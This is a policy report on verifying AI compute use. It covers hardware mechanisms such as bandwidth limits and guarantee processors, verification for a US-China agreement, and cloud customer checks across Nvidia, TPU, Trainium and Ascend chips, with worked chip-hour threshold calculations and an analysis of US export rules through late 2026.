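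Inspectors could put sensors on the cables between groups of chips to measure how much data passes through. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes limiting that traffic. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to everything else. Training a large model across several groups would then be inefficient, but the chips could still be used to answer users' questions. Inspectors wouldn't need to see any code, but they would need access to the building and would have to check that nobody had added another cable.

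The size of the group would depend on the accelerator. Google can connect 9,216 TPUv7s in one system, and Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C chips. A limit of 128 chips would split both systems and could slow legitimate work. A limit high enough to keep a full TPU system intact would allow a lot of training inside it.

The approach may also become less useful as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari notes that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A sensor that detects only heavy traffic might miss this kind of training.

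### Adding a guarantee processor

A guarantee processor is a small, separate chip that sits between an accelerator and the rest of the system. It would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the accelerator, and could sign a record of how much computation the accelerator had done. It could also record cryptographic fingerprints of the training data, or show that the accelerator had not done a certain kind of work. A sealed case would protect the processor, which would erase its secret keys if someone broke in.

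The processor could establish far more than a power meter could. Its own key could also identify an accelerator that has no key. Researchers recommend open designs such as Caliptra for the processor.

Nobody has yet shown how much an accelerator would slow down if all its data had to pass through the processor. Ansari also points out that relying on one processor creates a single point of failure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Its designers expect that strong physical protection could take several years.

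A guarantee processor would also depend more on the chip designer than the other methods would, because engineers would need to know how the accelerator communicates with the rest of the system, and Google or Huawei may not publish enough detail. The owner would have to let someone modify every server.

### What a US-Chinese agreement would need

Inspecting one data center doesn't show whether a country has others. The International Atomic Energy Agency learned this in Iraq, where its inspections of declared sites failed to detect a secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s. The United States and China would each have to list their AI data centers and the accelerators in them. Each would then use satellites, chip production records and informants to look for sites missing from the other's list. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents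 if it actively tried, though the upper end would be difficult.

The two governments would also need meters, cameras and sensors that both trusted. China might suspect that an American power meter was being used to spy, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese one was being used to hide a training run. They could build the devices together from a published design, then let each side choose some at random to take apart and others to install. Seals and regular visits would help protect the installed devices.

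Inspectors could check the declared work by rerunning a random sample of it in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. That data center would need the same kinds of chips that did the original work, such as Huawei's Ascend 910Cs for Chinese work and TPUs for Google's. Software written for Ascend won't run on an Nvidia GPU without changes. Even the same program can give slightly different results on another chip, because computers round numbers after each operation and the other chip may add them in a different order. The US government would have to decide whether to allow TPUs into a facility that Chinese officials could enter, and the inspectors would have to make sure that neither side had supplied specially modified chips.

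The inspectors wouldn't have to account for every hour of computing. A data center with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 95% of them, 360,000 would be unexplained. If each chip had a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of it, those hours would allow about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the EU's threshold. But the unexplained hours at 20 such data centers could together reach the threshold in a month, so the inspectors would need to add them up across the whole country.

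China would also need a reason to accept such checks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified AI rules should be allowed to import advanced chips. Access to those imports would matter a lot to China while Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's, but less if Chinese companies can eventually make enough accelerators themselves.

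## Applying customer verification to a cloud with mixed chips

A cloud provider can measure a customer's computing from its own billing records, which show how many accelerators of each type the customer used and for how many hours. It needs no power meter or help from the chip designer. In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government use those records to oversee the largest AI developers. Microsoft had already suggested customer checks for AI, but Egan and Heim worked out what a computing provider would do at each step. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gave providers four jobs: protecting customers' models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers declare, and cutting off those who break the rules.

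The US government has adopted only parts of this, and its November 2026 rule on remote access covers only certain chips.

### Identifying the customer and its owners

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It would also collect the names, nationalities, home addresses and identification numbers of the company's beneficial owners, and check all of this against government registries. The customer would describe the purpose of its work in general terms.

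Egan and Heim use the definition of a beneficial owner in US Treasury rules, which is a person who has substantial control over a company or holds at least 25% of it. Export rules use other tests, which a provider should also apply. Under the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers to check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The license requirement depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

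A third test, the Affiliates Rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is on hold. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* explains that the rule extends blacklist restrictions to any company in which blacklisted companies together own 50% or more. BIS suspended the rule in November 2025 and has extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

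Suppose three blacklisted Chinese companies each own 20% of a Singapore start-up and its founder owns the other 40%. A provider that recorded only owners above 25% would record only the founder. The suspended rule would add up the three companies' stakes, which total 60%, and restrict the start-up. It isn't obvious that the start-up has a Chinese ultimate parent, because no single company controls it. The provider should therefore record every owner it can find and the size of each stake, so that it can check the customer again if the suspension ends.

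### Screening

The provider then compares the names with the Entity List and the Treasury's sanctions list. Egan and Heim add several warning signs, such as unclear funding, directors with ties to a country of concern, large data transfers to that country, or a request for far more computing than today's leading models need. None of these proves wrongdoing. The provider would report customers that matched a high-risk profile, and the government would decide what to do.

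Avellar and Grunewald rate enhanced customer checks, which use software to search corporate filings for hidden owners, as medium in effectiveness. Their rating applies to chip exporters, which can run the check before a sale but can't use it to monitor the buyer afterward. A cloud provider is better placed because it can repeat the check every month while the customer is using its machines.

Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to checking whether a customer's declared use fits its line of business. The check would still flag a furniture wholesaler that rented 2,000 GPUs, but a smuggler can register a company with a more plausible business.

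### Adding up use across different chips

Egan and Heim would apply the full procedure only to customers above a threshold of total computation. The provider can estimate that total from its bills:

operations = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak that the chip actually reaches. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, which President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used for reporting and which is ten times the EU's threshold. At 40% utilization, an H100 running 16-bit arithmetic would reach 10^26 operations after:

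10^26 ÷ (3,600 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 70 million chip-hours

The same calculation works for the other accelerators, using 16-bit peaks of 2,307 trillion for Google's TPUv7, 671 trillion for Amazon's Trainium3 and 752 trillion for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The table gives the results in millions of chip-hours:

| Accelerator | 16-bit, 30% utilization | 16-bit, 40% | 16-bit, 50% | 8-bit, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
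| Nvidia H100 | 94 | 70 | 56 | 35 |
| Google TPUv7 | 40 | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 138 | 104 | 83 | 28 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 123 | 92 | 74 | No 8-bit floating-point mode |

The newer Ascend 950 does have an 8-bit floating-point mode and would need about 69 million chip-hours at 40% utilization.

Changing the number format can matter more than changing the assumed utilization. It can also reverse which of two chips is faster. A Trainium3 needs about 50% more hours than an H100 for 16-bit work, but fewer hours for 8-bit work, so a provider can't use one fixed conversion rate between them. H100-equivalents, which compare 8-bit speeds, would make a 16-bit job on Trainium3 look almost twice as large as it was.

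The provider may not know which format a customer uses, because that depends on the customer's software. Suppose a customer has used 40 million H100-hours at 40% utilization. The total is about 5.7 × 10^25 operations if the work was in 16-bit numbers, which is well below the threshold, or 1.1 × 10^26 if it was in 8-bit numbers, which is above it. Many training runs mix the two formats, and the true total would then be somewhere in between.

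A provider can begin with a limit on chip-hours, which requires no information from the customer. Even at its full 8-bit speed, an H100 needs 14 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations. A TPUv7 needs about 6 million and a Trainium3 about 11 million. A customer that stays below the limit for its chip cannot reach the 10^26 threshold, whatever format it uses or utilization it achieves. If a customer exceeds the limit, the provider can ask for both.

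For a customer that uses several chips, the provider adds up the fractions of the threshold. If a Google Cloud customer has used 20 million H100-hours and 12 million TPUv7-hours for 16-bit work at 40% utilization, the sum is:

20 ÷ 70 + 12 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.69

The customer has reached about 69% of the threshold. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%, so Google would have received the first but not the second. The same hours of 8-bit computation would amount to 137% of the threshold.

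A regulator could avoid this problem by defining the threshold in operations multiplied by bit length, as total processing performance does for a chip's speed. An H100-hour would then count about the same in either format. But a 16-bit job on Trainium3 would count for more than it should if the provider used the chip's official score.

The provider also needs to check what each billing unit counts. An hour on a server with eight H100s is eight chip-hours. A TPUv7 appears to software as two devices, so a provider that counted devices and multiplied by the speed of the whole chip would get double the correct result.

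A customer's total computing use can exceed what it used to train any one model. Egan and Heim note that experiments and failed attempts can raise the computing used in development to between two and four times that of the final training run. A customer that has reached 10^26 operations may have trained a model with only a quarter of that, or may have spent much of it answering users' questions. The total alone is only a reason to ask the customer how it used the computing, though workload classification could help separate training from inference.

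### Reporting, refusing and stopping service

Egan and Heim want providers to finish identity checks before a customer reaches the threshold, and to cut off access at that point if the checks are incomplete. They expect few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because most either use very little or plan from the start to use a great deal. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 70 million H100-hours cost $140 million, and a customer would not spend that much without talking to the provider's sales staff.

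A useful report to the government would list the raw chip-hours for each accelerator model along with the assumed format and utilization. Officials could then redo the calculation if they disagreed with an assumption or changed the threshold.

Cloud customer verification could face the same weak enforcement and evasion as bank reporting rules. For the first decade or so of the US Bank Secrecy Act, regulators rarely enforced its reporting duties and banks often ignored them. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also split large cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting threshold, which is now a crime in itself.

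An AI developer could do the same. If it divided 10^26 operations equally among five cloud companies, each would see 2 × 10^25, which is below the 50% warning. Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customer lists, possibly with a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which reveals only the names that two lists share. Competitors would need legal advice or new legislation first, because US antitrust law may restrict such exchanges.

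### Auditing what the provider supplied

A provider could also ignore or hide a customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, in which an auditor checks how much computing capacity a cloud company has supplied to its customers. They rate the method as novel, medium in effectiveness and relatively invasive. They also give a medium effectiveness rating to audits of whether an exporter has checked its customers properly.

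One way to carry out a provisioning audit would be to make the hours balance for each type of accelerator:

chip-hours available = hours rented out + the provider's own use + idle time + repairs

The auditor could take the number of chips from an inventory and the rented hours from invoices. The provider's own use is the hardest part to check. A neocloud that rents out nearly all its chips has few remaining hours in which it could conceal a customer's use. Google can truthfully attribute a huge number of TPU-hours to its own researchers and services, so an auditor would need records of which internal team used them.

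### The law on December 5, 2026

BIS concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule for American cloud providers. It would have required them to record each foreign customer's name, address, payment method and contact details, and to report any that trained a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to keep records on large domestic customers too, because an American company could also develop a dangerous model.

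President Trump's January 2021 order was the legal basis for the proposal's customer identification requirements, and Biden's 2023 order was the basis for its AI reports. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal.

In January 2026, BIS set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One condition requires the recipient to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese cloud provider that buys American chips under a license with this condition must therefore verify its customers under US rules, though BIS would struggle to inspect its files.

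The same month, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 and sent it to the Senate. The bill would let BIS control remote access to a chip directly, as well as the chip's movement. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes it as allowing cloud providers to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily. It could protect a provider that wants to report a customer, but it wouldn't require providers to look for misuse.

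The November rule has more force. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips that it knows will go to a data center providing a large amount of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, so the officials who must interpret the rule did not write it.

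These are the main measures, together with the closest equivalents in the EU and China:

| Measure | Who has the duty | Does it depend on the chip? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Commerce proposal | American cloud providers | No | Apparently never final |
| Remote Access Security Act | Would depend on BIS's rules | Yes, it concerns controlled items | Passed by the House |
| Cloud Security Act | Nobody, reporting is voluntary | It concerns access to restricted chips | Introduced |
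| November 2026 rule | Exporters, data center owners and operators | Yes | In force |
| EU AI Act | Developers of large models | No | In force |
| China's 2022 anti-fraud law | Cloud providers in China | No | In force |

The EU's AI Act places no comparable duty on cloud providers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines let developers estimate the total from the number of chips, running time, peak speed and utilization, with an error of up to 30%. Choosing the wrong number format could easily produce a larger error.

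China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud requires cloud providers, including those using Ascend chips, to obtain customers' real identities and refuse service to anyone who won't identify themselves. The requirement applies regardless of how much computing a customer uses, and the information is available to the Chinese government rather than the US government.

### Applying the November threshold to mixed chips

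The November rule uses a threshold of 12 million in aggregate total processing performance. This measures capacity rather than total work. Dividing 12 million by each chip's score gives the approximate number of chips:

| Accelerator | Score per chip | Chips at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 758 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| Google TPUv7 | 36,912 | 325 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 20,136 | 596 |
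| Huawei Ascend 910C | 12,032 | 997 |

A data center that gives a Chinese company 400 H100s and 200 TPUv7s is above the threshold, although neither group of chips would reach it alone:

400 × 15,824 + 200 × 36,912 ≈ 13.7 million

According to Morrison Foerster, an operator must also count "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and work as one. The rule is less clear about whether the operator must add up the computing it provides to all its Chinese customers, because the background section refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. A cautious provider would include all of these customers in one total until BIS clarifies this.

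The threshold doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips, so a customer can stay below it and still do a lot of computing. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 16-bit operations in a year, almost enough to reach the EU's threshold. They could perform twice as many 8-bit operations.

The rule combines the two meanings of "know your customer", because an exporter such as Nvidia now also has to ask who will rent the chip. The rule also applies after delivery. A data center that later takes on enough Chinese customers to cross the threshold needs a license for the change of use, even if it bought the chips secondhand. Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue.

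Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos, are exempt, so the provider must know what a customer does as well as who it is. A Chinese video company could rent 5,000 GPUs for recommendations and use some of them at night to train a language model, which the identity check would not detect.

### Does customer verification ignore the chip?

The identity check works for a cloud with mixed chips, and the 2024 proposal would have applied to an American cloud regardless of its hardware. Calculating how much computing a customer used requires the chip's speed and number format, but this can be done for any accelerator with a reliable data sheet.

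The November rule is different because its legal basis is the export of a controlled chip, which gives it some reach over foreign providers. A Malaysian cloud needs US permission to receive or reassign the GPUs, even though it has no general duty to obey American law. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule keeps the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. That weakens the argument that a TPU shipped straight from an Asian factory to a friendly country falls outside US rules.

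Customer verification is harder for the US to enforce on a Malaysian cloud that runs Huawei's Ascend chips. The chips are probably subject to US rules, so the license requirement could formally apply. But Huawei has little reason to seek a license, and BIS can't threaten to withhold chips that the US doesn't supply.

The hardware test can also miss American chips. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H20s have a combined score of nearly 24 million, twice the threshold, but the rule covers only listed categories of chips, and the H20 falls just outside them. A data center full of H20s could therefore serve Chinese companies without triggering this license requirement, while one with 800 H100s could not.

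Chips in the United States are outside the rule too, because nobody exports them. If a Chinese company rents H100s in Virginia, its provider needs no license under the November rule. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap by giving BIS authority over remote access. Requiring American providers to verify their customers would also close it and cover H20s and TPUs as well as H100s, but it wouldn't bind the Malaysian cloud. A government that wants to cover both American providers and the Malaysian cloud has to combine a rule for providers with a rule for chips.

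### What went unnoticed at Shenzhen University

In August 2024, Reuters reported that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. US rules barred selling either chip to China without a license. The project's purpose wasn't public. Reuters found the purchase in one of more than 50 Chinese tender documents it reviewed, and identified at least 11 Chinese organizations that had sought restricted American technology through the cloud.

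Renting the chips was legal, and no rule required Amazon to report it to the government. The university bought the service through a reseller, so Amazon might not have known who the final user was. For this reason, the 2024 proposal would have made foreign resellers check customers' identities too.

The amount of computing was small. At an assumed $10 per H100-hour, the whole budget would have bought 2,800 chip-hours, or about 4 × 10^21 operations at 40% utilization, which is 0.004% of 10^26. The same money would have rented 758 H100s, the November rule's threshold, for less than four hours. If the servers were in the United States, the rule wouldn't have applied.

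Egan and Heim's full procedure would have let the purchase through by design, since it is meant for the few customers that could train a leading model. They also suggest a lighter identity check for all cloud accounts, which would have produced a record. The case is therefore a good argument for basic checks on everyone, but it provides little evidence about whether a high reporting threshold would work.

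A purchase that The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 is a better test of the new rule. An Indonesian data center obtained about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for use by INF Tech, a company in Shanghai. If each chip is scored as a B200, their total score is about 83 million, seven times the November threshold. The arrangement was apparently legal at the time. A similar one would now need a license, and the provider would have to consider where its customer is headquartered.

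### A company that trains on its own chips

Heim and colleagues would count a company such as Google as a computing provider even when it is its own customer, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling the work internal. Google would treat its research teams like customers and record their chip-hours the same way.

A large company could fairly easily apply customer verification to its own teams, because it already has to divide scarce accelerators among them. Verification would be weaker, though, because the provider and the customer have the same chief executive. Google's cloud division is unlikely to cut off Google's own AI laboratory the way a bank can refuse a suspicious client. An outside auditor would need to see the internal records and compare them with the number of chips.

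The duty can also fall on the developer, as it does under the EU AI Act and under California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The California act applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. A developer knows its number format and utilization, so it can calculate the total more accurately than a cloud provider. But it also has more reason to report a total just below the threshold, and the provider's chip-hours would help check that figure.

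### A buyer with its own data center

When a company buys accelerators and runs them in its own building, no cloud provider verifies its identity or adds up its use. TPU sales will make this more common for custom accelerators. The seller knows who took delivery, but it doesn't see how many hours the chips run.

The usual reply is to require data center owners to report. In September 2024, BIS proposed quarterly reports from American companies that had, or planned to have within six months, a computing cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations per second. Developers planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would also have had to file them. The proposal depended on the executive order that Trump revoked four months later.

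At 16-bit precision, that threshold equals about 101,000 H100s, 43,000 TPUv7s, 149,000 Trainium3s or 133,000 Ascend 910Cs. An owner can calculate this without knowing how busy the chips are. At 8-bit precision, however, only 22,000 TPUv7s would reach the threshold, so a rule for owners should name the number format or use total processing performance.

Owner reports would show that a company could train a large model, but not whether it was doing so. A company could also avoid reporting by keeping each cluster just below the limit, unless the rule counted linked sites together, as the November rule does. Officials could check the reported number of chips against the seller's deliveries and the building's electricity use.

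One small example of owner reporting already exists. American companies that file reports are exempt from the November rule's license requirement for five countries. The reports are due monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Extending such reports to data centers in the United States would cover far more computing power, but an export rule can't do that.

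### A provider under another country's law

A customer that fails a check in one country can try a provider in another. Egan and Heim would address this through an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and lists countries that don't meet them. Countries would adopt the same customer checks, and the United States could refuse to supply chips to those that didn't.

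The November rule already contains a version of that threat. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict their imports, require more chip licenses or blacklist the companies involved. This should influence Malaysia, which wants American accelerators. It will have less effect on a country that can get enough accelerators from Huawei, though few can now.

Foreign providers may also face conflicting duties. A European cloud provider that sent the home addresses and identification numbers of a customer's owners to the US government would need a legal basis under EU data protection law. An agreement could let each provider report to its own government, which would share only cases that met a common threshold.

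Since November 2023, BIS has required a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' own data centers abroad, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. A Chinese company that runs Ascend chips in its own data center in China has no cloud provider, needs no American chips and answers to Chinese law. A US customer verification rule would bind no one there, so any information would have to come from the Chinese government or from outside checks that work on any data center.
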